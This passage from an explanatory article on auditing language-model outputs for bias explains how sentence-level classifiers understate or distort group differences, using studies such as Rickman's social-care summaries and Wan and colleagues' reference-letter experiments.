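| toxic-bert | 71.7% | 100.0% | 55.9% |

Toxic-bert flagged every sentence as biased, so its precision of 55.9% is just the share of biased sentences in the test set. Any program that labelled all thousand sentences "biased" would get the same scores. The F1 score is 71.7%, but the macro-F1 would be only 0.36.

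It would be strange for a toxicity classifier to find all 1,000 news sentences toxic, so the result may have a technical cause. Toxic-bert has six labels, each for a kind of toxicity, and none for harmless text. A script that takes the top label and ignores its score would therefore flag every sentence. If the second round used such a script, it didn't test toxic-bert.

Bias-detector won the round, and Ghosh and Werner chose it because BABE is made for bias detection. Its 85.8% may be too high, since Ghosh and colleagues may have trained it on the test sentences. More important for an auditor, the deciding test was about slanted news, while Ghosh and Werner write that their application targets harm directed at people and groups in any kind of prompt or answer. For that reason, they rejected categories from media research for the second classifier and chose one built around generalisations,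 unfairness and stereotypes.

The second classifier, which detects stereotypes, has a reported macro-F1 of 0.80 on its own dataset, but it only receives sentences that bias-detector flags. If a chatbot writes in a calm tone that women are better suited to supporting roles, and bias-detector scores the sentence at 0.3, the second classifier never processes it.

### The same detector on generated news

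*AutoJourn*, published in July 2026 with Ghosh as its first author, applies the same two classifiers to news articles written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. It also rewrites flagged sentences in neutral language and uses bias-detector to score the results. "Bias reduction" is the relative fall in that score after rewriting, and the best version achieved 91.5%. Most of the test material came from Wikipedia, with a few sentences from BABE and from generated news. The result shows that the rewriting removes the words that bias-detector reacts to, but human judges would be needed to establish whether readers find the new sentences fairer.

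A sample report from the system is a rare example of what the detector flags in generated text. One sentence from an article on trade says that the US-China conflict "serves as a poignant example" of how complex trade agreements are. The detector gave it a bias score of 0.82, and the second classifier labelled it as nationality bias with a score of 0.99. Another sentence says that relations between the two countries "will require a careful blend of diplomacy, economic foresight, and adaptive strategies". It scored 0.67 for bias and 1.00 for nationality bias, and the rewriting function deleted the word "careful".

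Most readers would call both sentences bland. They come from a single demonstration and have no human labels, so we can't use them to estimate a false-alarm rate. But the detector flagged nothing in nine answers from MiniMax and did flag GPT-4o's plea for careful diplomacy, so a low score for one chatbot doesn't mean false alarms will be rare on generated text in general.

### Screening classifiers on identical records

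Rickman's study is closer to what most auditors need because it deals with real assessments of people and compares groups. Before scoring any summaries, Rickman also checked whether the classifiers themselves react to gender, a precaution the chatbot test lacked.

He had excluded pairs of care records that mentioned domestic violence or sex-specific body parts, because swapping the pronouns in those would not produce a comparable situation. He had also discarded pairs whose two versions differed in the number of sentences or, ignoring gendered words, in the number of words per sentence. Any consistent difference in the scores of the remaining pairs had to come from the classifier.

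Rickman tested three classifiers. SiEBERT, which was trained on reviews and social media posts, labels each sentence positive (1) or negative (0). Regard and a popular sentiment classifier based on DistilBERT each give a score between 0 and 1. The DistilBERT classifier scored the male versions an average of 0.0071 lower than the female ones, a difference far too consistent to be explained by chance, so Rickman dropped it. He kept Regard and SiEBERT because their differences were below 0.001 and could easily be due to chance.

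A difference of 0.0071 on a scale from 0 to 1 is small, but it is close to the gap of 0.0069 between women and men that Rickman later found when he used Regard to score summaries written by Google's Gemma. The two scales aren't strictly comparable. Still, had he kept the DistilBERT classifier, it might have produced a gap of about that size for a language model that treated men and women exactly alike. Men would also have scored lower, as they did in the Gemma summaries, so the error would have seemed to confirm that finding.

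The screening can only rule out classifiers that score matching texts differently, so a classifier that gave every text a score of 0.5 would pass perfectly. Regard and SiEBERT passed, but this did not show whether they can detect differences between texts that don't match, or how accurate they are on care records, which neither was trained on. Rickman would have preferred a sentiment classifier made for care records, but none was available. He adds that building one would require subjective decisions about how positive or negative each condition or care need is.

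### Small gaps in the scores

Rickman compared Llama 3 and Gemma, both released in 2024, with two models from 2019, Meta's BART and Google's T5, which he included as benchmarks. The table shows the average score of the women's summaries minus that of the men's, so a negative figure means that the men's summaries scored as more positive.

| Model | Regard | SiEBERT |
|---|---|---|
| BART | −0.0036 | 0.0094 |
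| T5 | −0.0049 | −0.0100 |
| Llama 3 | −0.0021 | −0.0055 |
| Gemma | 0.0069 | 0.0420 |

SiEBERT labels each sentence as 1 or 0, so its figure for Gemma means that about four more sentences per hundred counted as positive in the women's summaries than in the men's. Regard's figure is less than a hundredth of its scale. The classifiers differ even on which sex BART described more positively.

The gaps for Gemma are small but statistically robust. Rickman resampled his data 1,000 times and repeated the analysis on each sample. Gemma's gap was significant at the 5% level in 962 samples with Regard and in all 1,000 with SiEBERT. For Llama 3, the counts were 32 and 40, about what chance would produce. The counts for BART and T5 fell in between, and their gaps lost significance under some of the other statistical models he tried.

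Rickman needed a large sample to establish this, with six summaries of each version of each record, or 3,702 pairs for every language model. The auditor in the recruitment example has 100 pairs of reports. If the scores had the same scatter, the standard error of the gap (its typical chance variation) would be about 0.011 for Regard and 0.026 for SiEBERT. A gap generally has to be about twice its standard error to be significant. Gemma's would be smaller than that with both classifiers, so an audit of ordinary size would probably have reported no significant gap for the model in which Rickman found the most bias.

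The length of the summaries affected the scores more than gender did. Going from the shortest setting to no limit raised the average Regard score by 0.045, more than six times Gemma's gender gap on that classifier. It lowered the average SiEBERT score by 0.084, twice the gender gap on SiEBERT. An auditor using only one classifier would not have known that the other's scores moved in the opposite direction. If a language model wrote longer reports about one group, length could create or cancel a gap in scores between the groups.

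The two classifiers' scores were almost uncorrelated, so a quirk of one classifier is unlikely to explain both results for Gemma. This makes their agreement a little more convincing. But the results agree only that there was a difference, and Rickman had to look at the words to find out what it was.

### What the word counts added

Rickman listed terms for four themes, such as physical health, and compared how often the terms in each list appeared in summaries of men and women. He then compared the frequency of every word, correcting for the large number of tests. The terms appeared equally often in the male and female versions of each record, so any imbalance in the summaries came from the language model.

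Gemma used about 5% more physical-health terms for men than for women (15,065 against 14,391) and 8% more mental-health terms (3,623 against 3,351). Some of the single words were far more lopsided:

| Word in Gemma's summaries | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| disabled | 1 | 18 |
| complex | 105 | 167 |
| unable | 276 | 373 |
| require | 1,498 | 1,845 |
| despite | 753 | 478 |
| text | 5,042 | 2,726 |

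The last row comes from a pattern in Gemma's summaries that no bias classifier tests for. Summaries about women often opened by describing the document ("The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs"), while those about men opened by describing the man ("Mr Smith has care needs"). The word "despite" typically occurred in statements that a woman was coping in spite of her impairments.

Counts like these also explain why the average scores moved so little. "Disabled" occurs 19 times in Gemma's 7,404 summaries. Even if every sentence containing it had received the worst possible score, the average would hardly have changed. But the word's presence in the 18 men's summaries, and its absence from those of the women with the same records, may matter a good deal to whoever decides on their care.

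The extra diagnoses in the men's summaries were nearly all real, and the women's summaries had left them out. Rickman checked whether the models had invented illnesses for men by searching all the summaries from the four models for 54 medical terms and comparing them with the records. Out of about 1.6 million opportunities for an invented diagnosis, he found 18, of which 11 were in summaries about women.

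Word counts can also miss differences in how women and men are described. BART used mental-health terms about equally often for both sexes overall, but "emotional" occurred 33 times for women and 6 times for men, while "anxious" occurred once for women and 30 times for men. In another case, BART added a sentence to a woman's summary saying that she "continues to make unwise decisions about her care needs", which was absent from the man's. Across the whole study, "unwise" occurred 12 times for women and 5 times for men, too few for the difference to be statistically significant. Rickman says that even one such sentence could make a practical difference to a professional who acts on it.

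### A higher score for the group that loses out

The wording of Gemma's summaries suggests a bias against women, but an auditor who had only the classifier scores would conclude the opposite, since the women's summaries scored as more positive. In one pair, both summaries describe an 84-year-old who lives alone. The man has "a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility". The woman's summary reads: "Despite her limitations, she is independent and able to maintain her personal care." In another pair, the man's summary includes "a serious fall and fractured bone in his neck", while the woman's covers only her current situation and healthcare needs.

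A sentiment classifier will tend to score a fractured neck as negative and independence as positive. When Gemma softened or dropped a woman's health problem, it probably improved her summary's score, but it also weakened her case for help, because care services go to people according to need. This is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Some differences raised men's scores instead, such as "happy", which Gemma used 387 times for men and 272 times for women. But the theme counts fit the explanation, since Gemma mentioned illness more often in the summaries that scored as more negative.

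A developer who trusted the scores could close the gap by softening the men's summaries as well. The classifier would then score the men's and women's summaries equally, but care managers would have less information about everyone.

A positive score can be good or bad for the subject of a text, depending on the text's purpose. Praise benefits the subject of a product review or a newspaper profile, but a needs assessment gets someone help by frankly describing what they can't do. Regard and SiEBERT have no information about the text's purpose, so the auditor has to decide before the audit whether higher or lower scores would count as harm, and may find that neither consistently does.

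### No difference for Llama 3

Llama 3's summaries showed no significant gender difference in either classifier's scores, in any of the four themes, or in any single word. This is much stronger evidence of equal treatment than the classifier results alone, because the word counts did detect differences in Gemma's summaries of the same records. Rickman repeated the analysis on about 400 synthetic case notes and again found differences for Gemma and none for Llama 3.

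Rickman notes that his methods may miss subtler differences in framing, tone or text structure, and he suggests adding expert readers. Llama 3 had corrected the records' spelling and punctuation and written the swapped versions, so it was summarising text that it had already processed. The study doesn't test whether this made its summaries of the original and swapped versions more alike. It also covers only short records, of 200 to 500 words, about older people in one London borough. Rickman cites other research that found more gender bias in Llama 3 when it summarised Wikipedia content.

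All four language models are now old, so the results don't show how current models from Google or Meta treat men and women. *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* (2025), a statement from Rickman's employer, the London School of Economics, reports that more than half of England's local authorities were using language models to support social workers, but that it was unclear which models. The lesson about measurement is less dated, because auditors can still download Regard and SiEBERT and run them unchanged on text from newer models.

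## Why can sentence labels give nearly equal totals when the reports differ?

Gemma left out more of women's health problems than of men's, but the average scores of the two sets of care summaries hardly differed. This is partly because a classifier's mistakes usually pull the totals for two groups towards each other, and adding up the labels can lose more of the difference.

### How errors shrink a gap

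Suppose that in the recruitment example, careful readers would call 10% of the sentences about group A biased and 4% of those about group B. With 40 sentences per report, that averages 4 biased sentences for group A and 1.6 for group B. Suppose also that the classifier has a sensitivity of 0.30 and a specificity of 0.95 on these reports. Both figures are invented, but a low sensitivity is plausible for a classifier trained on loaded political wording.

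In an average report on A, the classifier flags 30% of the 4 biased sentences (1.2) and 5% of the 36 unbiased ones (1.8), or 3.0 in total. At the same rates, it flags 0.48 of the 1.6 biased sentences and 1.92 of the 38.4 unbiased ones in an average report on B, or 2.4 in total. Most of the flags in both groups are false. The classifier flags 7.5% of sentences on A and 6.0% on B, a gap of 1.5 points when the true gap is 6 points.

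For any true share of biased sentences, p, the calculation is:

flagged share = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

Collecting the terms that contain p gives:

flagged share = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × p

If the classifier makes errors at the same rates in both groups, the first part is the same for both and disappears when the auditor subtracts one share from the other:

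flagged gap = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true gap

In the example, the factor is 0.30 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.25. The gap shrinks because the classifier misses more biased sentences in the group with more bias and wrongly flags more unbiased sentences in the other group.

The errors also limit how far the flagged share can move. *When Bayes goes bad* (2026), a paper on estimating how common a disease is from imperfect tests, points out that the share of positive tests must lie between 1 − specificity and sensitivity, which here are 5% and 30%. Even if every sentence about A were biased and no sentence about B were, the audit would report only 30% for A and 5% for B.

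Statisticians call the shrinkage factor Youden's J. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, derive the same formula for language models that judge other models' answers. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers*, explain it with a classifier that finds half of what it should and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The table applies several pairs of error rates to the recruitment firm's 6-point gap.

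| Classifier | Sensitivity | Specificity | Factor | 6 points become |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 6.0 |
| bias-detector on BABE | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 4.3 |
| Yeste and Rosso's example | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 2.7 |
| Recruitment example | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 1.5 |
| Flags every sentence | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.0 |

Even on the kind of news sentences it was made for, bias-detector would understate a gap between reports by more than a quarter. A classifier that flags every sentence, or none, would show no gap at all.

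Using a chatbot as the judge has the same problem. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. These errors shrink differences to 0.6 of their true size, so a difference of 10 points would appear as 6.

Yeste and Rosso also provide the closest real test of the formula. Their classifier labels sentences from news articles and party manifestos with the human values they appeal to, such as security or achievement. This isn't bias detection, but it also relies on adding up sentence labels, and they compared its totals with expert labels for 14,569 sentences. They set the classifier's thresholds so that it labelled each value about as often as the experts did, and its overall count of values came within 1% of theirs. Yet the differences it found between texts from nine source languages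 were, on average, only 58% as large as those in the expert labels, and it detected only about half of the clear ones. A correct overall total therefore doesn't guarantee correct comparisons. Some of the differences in the expert labels may reflect the annotators' habits, since a separate team labelled each language.

### Counting whole reports

An auditor might count reports instead of sentences and call a report biased if the classifier flags any sentence in it. With 40 sentences per report, this rule makes nearly every report look biased. If the flags are independent of one another, then:

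share of reports with a flag = 1 − (1 − flagged share)^40

That gives about 96% for A and 92% for B. If neither group's reports contained any bias, false alarms alone would still get 87% of them flagged. A perfect classifier would find at least one biased sentence in about 99% of A's reports and 80% of B's, so classifier errors cut the gap from 18 points to 4. Longer reports make the problem worse because each extra sentence adds another chance of a false alarm.

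Lee, Kross and colleagues (2023) report a similar result from a hospital trial in *Assessment of Natural Language Processing of Electronic Health Records*. They trained a classifier to find records of conversations about what seriously ill patients wanted from their care, and gave each note, and each patient, the score of the highest-scoring passage. With the threshold set to catch about 90% of true cases, specificity was 88% for single notes but only 70% for patients, who had about 18 notes each.

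Labelling whole texts can produce the same ceiling if the judge flags too readily. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) had four language models judge answers to prompts about Americans and North Koreans with mental health conditions. When each judge skipped answers from its own model family, the Llama judge flagged answers about North Koreans 2.33 times as often as answers about Americans, and the Mistral judge 3.90 times as often. Two Gemma judges, scoring largely the same answers, had ratios of 1.05 and 1.00. The smaller Gemma judge's ratio was 1.00 because it flagged every answer.

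An auditor who had used only a Gemma judge would have reported equal treatment. The study doesn't establish which judge was most accurate, because people didn't label the answers for bias. The Mistral ratio is also very uncertain (95% interval 1.5 to 16.6). But a ratio near 1 from a judge that flags nearly everything isn't evidence of equal treatment. The toxicity classifier toxic-bert failed in the opposite way and flagged none of the answers.

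### More data to find the same gap

A smaller gap is harder to tell from chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, an auditor with independent sentences needs roughly this many in each group:

sentences per group ≈ 7.85 × [a × (1 − a) + b × (1 − b)] ÷ (a − b)²

Here a and b are the flagged shares. With a perfect classifier, which would flag 10% and 4%, detecting the difference takes about 280 sentences per group, or seven reports. With the classifier in the example, which flags 7.5% and 6.0%, it takes about 4,400 sentences, or 110 reports. The recruitment audit has 100 reports per group, so by this estimate it is only slightly too small.

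But sentences in the same report aren't independent. They describe the same candidate and share a tone, so one flag makes another more likely. The usual correction multiplies the required number by:

1 + (sentences per report − 1) × correlation between sentences in a report

Even a correlation of 0.05 between sentences in the same report gives a design effect of 1 + 39 × 0.05 = 2.95. The auditor would then need about 13,000 sentences, or 324 reports, in each group. With only 100 reports in each group, the chance of detecting the gap falls to about one in three, so the auditor would most likely find no significant difference.

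Swapped pairs can recover some of this loss, because comparing the two reports in a pair removes the variation they share. How much this helps depends on how similar the paired reports are, which the auditor can measure. Ignoring the grouping of sentences can also make chance differences look significant. To avoid this, Yeste and Rosso calculated their margins of error by resampling whole documents rather than single sentences.

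Lee and colleagues calculated how classifier errors would affect their trial of 2,512 patients. With perfect measurement, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5.4 percentage points between its two arms. With their classifier alone, at a sensitivity of 82.5% and a specificity of 89.2%, the difference had to be 7.6 points for the same chance of detection. They decided to have people check the 0.8% of passages that the classifier flagged. This removes false alarms but can't recover cases the classifier missed.

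When bias is rare, specificity affects the required sample size more than the shrinkage factor suggests, because false alarms add noise as well as shrinking the gap. Raising the example classifier's sensitivity from 0.30 to 0.35 would widen the gap from 1.5 to 1.8 points, and so would raising its specificity from 0.95 to 1.00. But again assuming independent sentences, the higher sensitivity would cut the required sample from 4,400 to about 3,200 per group, while the higher specificity would cut it to about 1,000.

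This complicates the advice from Collot and colleagues to choose the judge with the highest J. In one of their cases, the first judge has a sensitivity of 0.76 and a specificity of 0.85, and the second has 0.57 and 0.92. The second has the higher macro-F1, but they prefer the first because its J is 0.61, against 0.49. The first would preserve more of the recruitment firm's gap, but both would need about 1,800 sentences per group to detect it, because the first judge's extra false alarms offset its advantage.

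### When the errors differ between groups

So far the classifier has made errors at the same rates in both groups. Suppose instead that its specificity is still 0.95 for A but 0.935 for B. This could happen if the language model wrote more enthusiastically about B, since words such as "very" slightly raise the scores of some classifiers. The flagged share for B becomes:

0.065 + (0.30 + 0.935 − 1) × 0.04 = 7.44%

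The flagged share for A is still 7.5%. The 6-point gap has practically disappeared, and adding more reports would not restore it. If the specificity for B were 0.92, B's flagged share would be 8.9%, and its reports would look more biased than A's.

An auditor could easily miss a difference this small. They would need about 3,800 labelled unbiased sentences from each group to have the same 80% chance of detecting a difference between false-alarm rates of 5% and 6.5%.

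Error rates can also differ more between types of text. For one value, concern for the welfare of others, Yeste and Rosso's classifier wrongly flagged 8.1% of the manifesto sentences that didn't express it, compared with 2.8% of such news sentences. It also found 55% of the true cases in manifestos and 41% in news. Manifestos did express this value more often, so these errors widened the measured gap. Across all 19 values, this widening happened to offset the usual shrinkage, and the measured differences between manifestos and news were 96% of their true size. Yeste and Rosso warn that the errors are not guaranteed to offset each other in another set of texts.

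Unequal errors can also reverse a result. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, used language models to mark how two other models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, answered biology exam questions. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate. One judge's marks put Gemma 12.7 points behind, with a 95% interval of roughly 8 to 17 points, and a second judge's put it 11.5 points behind. Both judges were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen. The first judge's interval looked convincing because it covered only sampling error, not the judge's mistakes.

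Contradictory results from two bias measures can be a sign of the same problem. In *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation*, Akyürek, Kocyigit and colleagues (2022) scored text from OpenAI's GPT-3 with two toxicity classifiers, Detoxify and Perspective API, and divided one group's average score by the other's. Using prompts from the BOLD benchmark and four generation settings, they got ratios between 1.60 and 1.83 with Detoxify and between 0.83 and 0.85 with Perspective, so the tools disagreed about which group's texts were more toxic. If both tools were measuring the same thing, at least one must have treated the groups' texts differently.

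### Dilution by harmless text

Even the true gap of 6 points may understate the difference between the reports. Language models tend to pad their reports with standard sentences, such as an introduction, a description of the role and an offer of further information. Suppose that 30 of the 40 sentences are padding of this kind, with no bias. The biased sentences are then all among the ten that assess the candidate, and they make up 40% of those ten for A and 16% for B. Padding reduces the gap from 24 points to 6, and the classifier reduces it further to 1.5.

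If the auditor scored only those ten sentences, the flagged shares would be 15% and 9%. Detecting that gap would take about 46 reports per group instead of 110, assuming independent sentences and the same error rates. But someone has to decide which sentences to leave out, and should do so before seeing the scores and without knowing which group a report is about.

Padding distorts the comparison more if one group gets more of it. If the model added 20 harmless sentences to each of A's reports, A's flagged share would drop from 7.5% to 6.7%, close to B's 6.0%, while false alarms would raise its flags per report from 3.0 to 4.0. An auditor would see the gap narrow in shares but widen in counts, even though the assessments had not changed.

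Akyürek and colleagues found an early example of dilution. They had GPT-2, a model from 2019, complete each BOLD prompt 20 times and scored the completions for toxicity. When they counted only the most toxic completion for each prompt, the average for Hispanic and Latino Americans was 1.32 times that for European Americans. When they counted the ten most toxic, the ratio was 1.05. For women compared with men, the ratio fell from 1.14 with the most toxic completion to 1.03 with the five most toxic.

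Both ways of counting are valid. An average describes the typical text, while the worst of 20 describes what will sometimes happen if the model writes many texts. A firm that produces thousands of candidate reports should care about both. The worst-case measure is less stable because it depends on few texts and on how many the auditor generates.

### Lost degree and direction

Applying a threshold discards the degree of bias. At a threshold of 0.5, a harsh sentence about A that scores 0.95 and a mildly slanted one about B that scores 0.55 each count as one flag. If the model's sentences about A typically score 0.40 and those about B 0.10, neither group gets any flags, and the audit shows no difference.

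The threshold also changes how much of a gap remains. With the default threshold of 0.5, Yeste and Rosso's classifier found 39% too few mentions of values, and the differences between source languages shrank to 38% of their proper size. With a threshold tuned for the best macro-F1, it found 28% too many mentions, and the differences shrank to 69% of their proper size.

Averaging the scores preserves how high or low each one is, but it still understates the differences between groups. Yeste and Rosso adjusted their classifier's scores so that about 30% of sentences with a score of 0.3 really expressed the value. Averaging these scores gave an almost perfect overall total, but differences between manifestos and news shrank to 66% of their true size, and those between languages to 37%. A score reflects only what the classifier picks up, so if one group's texts more often express something in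 ways it doesn't recognise, their average stays too low.

Differences can also cancel because a flag doesn't record the direction of the bias. Two sentences that exaggerate A's aggressiveness count the same as two that patronise B. Opposite differences in separate reports can cancel too. If reports on engineers contain two more flagged sentences for A, and an equal number of reports on nurses contain two more for B, the overall averages are identical. A breakdown by occupation would reveal this, but the auditor would have to think of making one.

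*Lost in Translation* (Kumar, 2026) may show opposite preferences cancelling out in the average scores of ten language models. The study measured whether a model considered a stereotyped sentence more likely than its opposite, on a scale where 0.5 means no preference. The average was 0.536 in English and 0.506 when the same items were in Hindi. Scores for individual items in the translated languages were, on the whole, as far from 0.5 as the English ones, so the lower average doesn't show that the preferences weakened. The items on which a model favoured the stereotype had partly changed, and the preferences balanced out more evenly. Kumar can't rule out that the models were reacting to quirks of the translated wording.

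### Absolute gaps and noise

One way to prevent cancelling is to ignore the sign of each difference. *Safety Alignment Illusion* (2026) does something similar in a multilingual stereotype test, clipping scores so that a preference for the opposite of a stereotype can't offset a preference for the stereotype. But random differences then no longer cancel either. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) shows mathematically that sampling noise raises several such measures, including the largest absolute difference between groups.

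For the absolute difference between two averages, more data reduces the problem. Kumar gives a formula for how far the average of n paired changes will typically lie from zero when nothing has really changed:

expected absolute gap = σ × √(2 ÷ (π × n))

where σ is the standard deviation of the changes. With σ at 0.20 and 360 items, the expected gap is about 0.008.

More data doesn't help if the auditor takes the absolute difference within each pair and then averages. Suppose the classifier flags 6% of sentences in both groups, and each flag is independent of the others. Two reports of 40 sentences will then differ by about 1.7 flags on average through chance alone, whether the audit has 100 pairs or 10,000. With the gap in the recruitment example, the average difference is about 1.8, so the measure hardly responds to the bias.

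*Bias of AI-generated content*, the 2024 study of model-written news, used a measure of this second kind. For each generated article, the researchers calculated how far the average sentiment about women, and separately about men, differed from the original. They then averaged the larger of the two absolute differences over thousands of articles. All seven language models scored between 0.14 and 0.17 on a sentiment scale from −1 to 1. The models varied much more, from 0.15 to 0.32, in how far their balance of male and female words differed from the originals.

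*Bias of AI-generated content* describes the sentiment gaps as substantial gender bias in every model. But the measure compares sentiment in generated articles with sentiment in the originals, not sentiment about women with sentiment about men, so a model that wrote more warmly about both would also score high. The study's breakdown by direction points to a different conclusion, because for six of the seven models, fewer than half of the generated articles were more negative about women than the originals, and for the seventh the share was 51%.

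Noise could explain much of the narrow range. Many articles contain only a few sentences about women or men, so their averages vary a lot. In the original articles, 80% of the average scores for women lay between −0.05 and 0.26. If these scores are roughly normally distributed, their standard deviation is about 0.12, and two unrelated articles by human journalists would differ by about 0.14 on average. Taking the larger of the differences for women and for men would raise that figure. The models' scores are therefore about what we would expect from comparing unrelated articles.

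The researchers did not test whether noise explains the range. They could have calculated the same measure for pairs of human-written articles about the same event, or had each model write every article twice and compared the versions. They also used only one sentiment tool, TextBlob, which they list as a limitation. The seven nearly equal scores may mean that the models were equally biased, or that the measure mostly reflected variation unrelated to gender.

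## Which kinds of bias cannot be seen in one sentence?

Some biases are not properties of any single sentence. A perfect sentence classifier would give every sentence the label trained readers would give it if they saw that sentence alone, so classifier errors could no longer shrink or distort a gap between two groups. But an audit using it could still find no gap in reports that treat the groups very differently.

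Write f(s) for the label of a sentence s, with 1 for biased and 0 for unbiased. The count for a report of n sentences is:

f(s₁) + f(s₂) + … + f(sₙ)

Rearranging the sentences leaves this sum unchanged. A fact the report leaves out has no sentence, so it adds nothing to it. Because f takes only one sentence as input, it gives "She supports her colleagues" the same label whether or not the reports on men contain similar praise.

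The invented extracts below come from the recruitment firm's swapped pairs.

### Supporting a team or leading it

According to the notes, the candidate was in charge of six people during a reorganisation. The report on A says, "The candidate supported a team of six through a difficult year." The report on B says, "The candidate led a team of six through a difficult year." Both sentences are complimentary, and someone who read only one report would have no reason to object. The bias is in the difference between "supported" and "led", but one pair of reports can't establish it because a language model's wording varies from run to run.

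Most later work on this pattern goes back to *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model* (Wan, Pu and colleagues, 2023), which asked ChatGPT for reference letters for two 22-year-old students, a woman called Kelly and a man called Joseph. ChatGPT described Kelly as a "well-liked member" of the academic community with excellent interpersonal skills, and Joseph as "a natural leader" and a role model, and neither description is objectionable.

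Psychologists call language *agentic* when it presents someone as assertive, influential and quick to take initiative, and *communal* when it presents them as helpful, caring and willing to accept direction. Wan and colleagues cite research on human-written letters showing that women get more communal descriptions. The research also shows that readers tend to see agentic descriptions as a better reason to hire someone, so a warm letter can put a candidate at a disadvantage.

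For the main experiment, the researchers made male and female swapped pairs from Wikipedia biographies. ChatGPT wrote 6,028 letters from them, half for each sex, and Alpaca, a small model from Stanford, wrote 4,228 usable ones. The researchers then calculated what share of the sentences in each letter was formal, positive or agentic, and compared the shares with t-tests:

t = (mean share for men − mean share for women) ÷ √(variance for men ÷ number of men's letters + variance for women ÷ number of women's letters)

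The t statistic is the gap divided by its typical chance variation, so a large positive t means that men's letters score higher by more than chance would explain.

Wan and colleagues used off-the-shelf classifiers for formality and positivity, the first trained on posts from Yahoo Answers and the second on film reviews, but they had to build their own for agency. They asked ChatGPT to rewrite online biographies in an agentic and a communal style, and fine-tuned BERT on a dataset of about 600 of these texts. The classifier got around 90% of its test set right, but that set had only about 60 texts, a tenth of the data.

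| Share of sentences | ChatGPT | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|
| Formal | t = 1.48 (p = 0.07) | t = 3.04 (p = 0.001) |
| Positive | t = 5.93 (p < 0.001) | t = 1.47 (p = 0.07) |
| Agentic | t = 10.47 (p < 0.001) | t = 8.42 (p < 0.001) |

Wan and colleagues report that men's letters were significantly more formal, positive and agentic for both models, but they counted any p-value below 0.1 as significant. At the usual 5% level, the differences in formality for ChatGPT and positivity for Alpaca would not be significant. The gap was clearest for agency in both models.

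A small gap can produce a large t-statistic if there are enough letters. With 3,014 letters for each sex, ChatGPT's agency gap works out at about 0.27 standard deviations and its positivity gap at about 0.15. An auditor with 100 letters per group would have roughly a one-in-two chance of finding the agency gap significant and about a one-in-five chance of finding the positivity gap significant.

The researchers also listed the words most typical of the letters for each sex, and these matched the stereotype less closely. In ChatGPT's letters, "warm" and "emotional" were among the ten most typical adjectives for women, but "kind" and "charming" were among the ten for men.

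### A second agency classifier

The study's obvious weakness was its home-made classifier. Wan and Chang (2024) tested it in *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?* as part of a new benchmark, LABE (Language Agency Bias Evaluation). They had ChatGPT rewrite sentences from Wikipedia biographies into agentic and communal versions, and two annotators checked the results. The table shows how several methods did on the 373 test sentences.

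| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Matching words against agentic and communal lists | 46.65% |
| Off-the-shelf sentiment classifier | 52.28% |
| Agency classifier from the letter study | 66.49% |
| LABE's own agency classifier | 91.69% |

Of these sentences, 199 were agentic, so labeling every sentence "agentic" would score 53%. The sentiment classifier scored slightly lower than that. Word matching's score exactly equals the share of communal sentences, so it apparently labeled every sentence communal.

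The letter study's classifier may have dropped from about 90% to 66% because it was trained on rewritten biographies and then used on single sentences. LABE's 91.69% could also be too high for real letters, because the test sentences came from the same ChatGPT paraphrasing as the training data and Wan and Chang removed ambiguous ones. In a real letter, the classifier must label even "I am pleased to write this recommendation" as either agentic or communal.

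An accuracy of 66% does not refute the finding about letters. A classifier that labels about two-thirds of each class correctly measures only about a third of the true gap, if its errors are equally common for men and women. In that case, the letter study understated the difference. Wan and Chang also scored letters from the earlier study with their better classifier, and the letters for men were still more agentic. The percentage of agentic sentences minus the percentage of communal ones was 4.64 points higher for men. Because the two percentages add up to 100, the share of agentic sentences was about 2.3 points higher. In letters of 15 sentences, that is about one extra agentic sentence in every three letters.

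Wan and Chang then had ChatGPT, Mistral and Llama 3 write new letters from short descriptions that gave a name, age, race, gender and occupation. The gaps were about twice as large, at 9.3 to 10.8 points. That is still less than one sentence per letter, so nobody could detect the difference by reading a single letter. In the reviews of professors that ChatGPT and Llama 3 wrote, Black women got the least agentic descriptions of any group.

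The paper's claim that language models are more gender-biased than human writers is less well supported. Wan and Chang had no human-written letters, so they used model-written letters from the earlier study in their place. For biographies, the human texts had a gap of 10.1 points, which was larger than the gap for two of the three models.

### Patterns across many texts

Researchers call this kind of pattern *distributional bias*. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), DeepMind's paper on its model Gopher, lists it among the problems to test for and describes it as a bias in "discourse about different groups of people". Distributional bias is visible only across many samples. One story about a female nurse is unobjectionable, but a model that makes almost every woman a nurse is biased. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) therefore had language models write stories about many occupations and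 looked at the ratio of male to female characters.

To find bias in which occupations people are given, an auditor has to record each occupation and compare how often it appears for each group. Labeling individual sentences as biased or unbiased misses this bias, because a sentence that says someone is a nurse is not biased by itself.

Here too, combining different situations can hide a difference. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), six models acted as recruiters and scored candidates from 1 to 10 for jobs advertised in agentic or communal language. Women averaged 6.72 for the agentic advertisements and 7.53 for the communal ones. Men averaged 6.85 and 7.11, a difference small enough to be due to chance. If an auditor combined both kinds of advertisement, women would average 7.1 and men 7.0, which would hide the effect of the wording on women's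 scores. The experiment measured scores rather than written assessments.

No study appears to have repeated the letter experiment on models released in 2025 or 2026. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) examines instead whether such bias passes into the writing of students who work with a language model. The closest to a repetition is *Who Gets Which Message?* (Islam, 2026), which applied similar word counts and formality tests to short messages about climate policy. GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large, all released in 2024, wrote these messages for different audiences. Messages for men tended to be more assertive, and those for women warmer. But the messages address their readers rather than assess them, so they don't show how the same models would write a reference.

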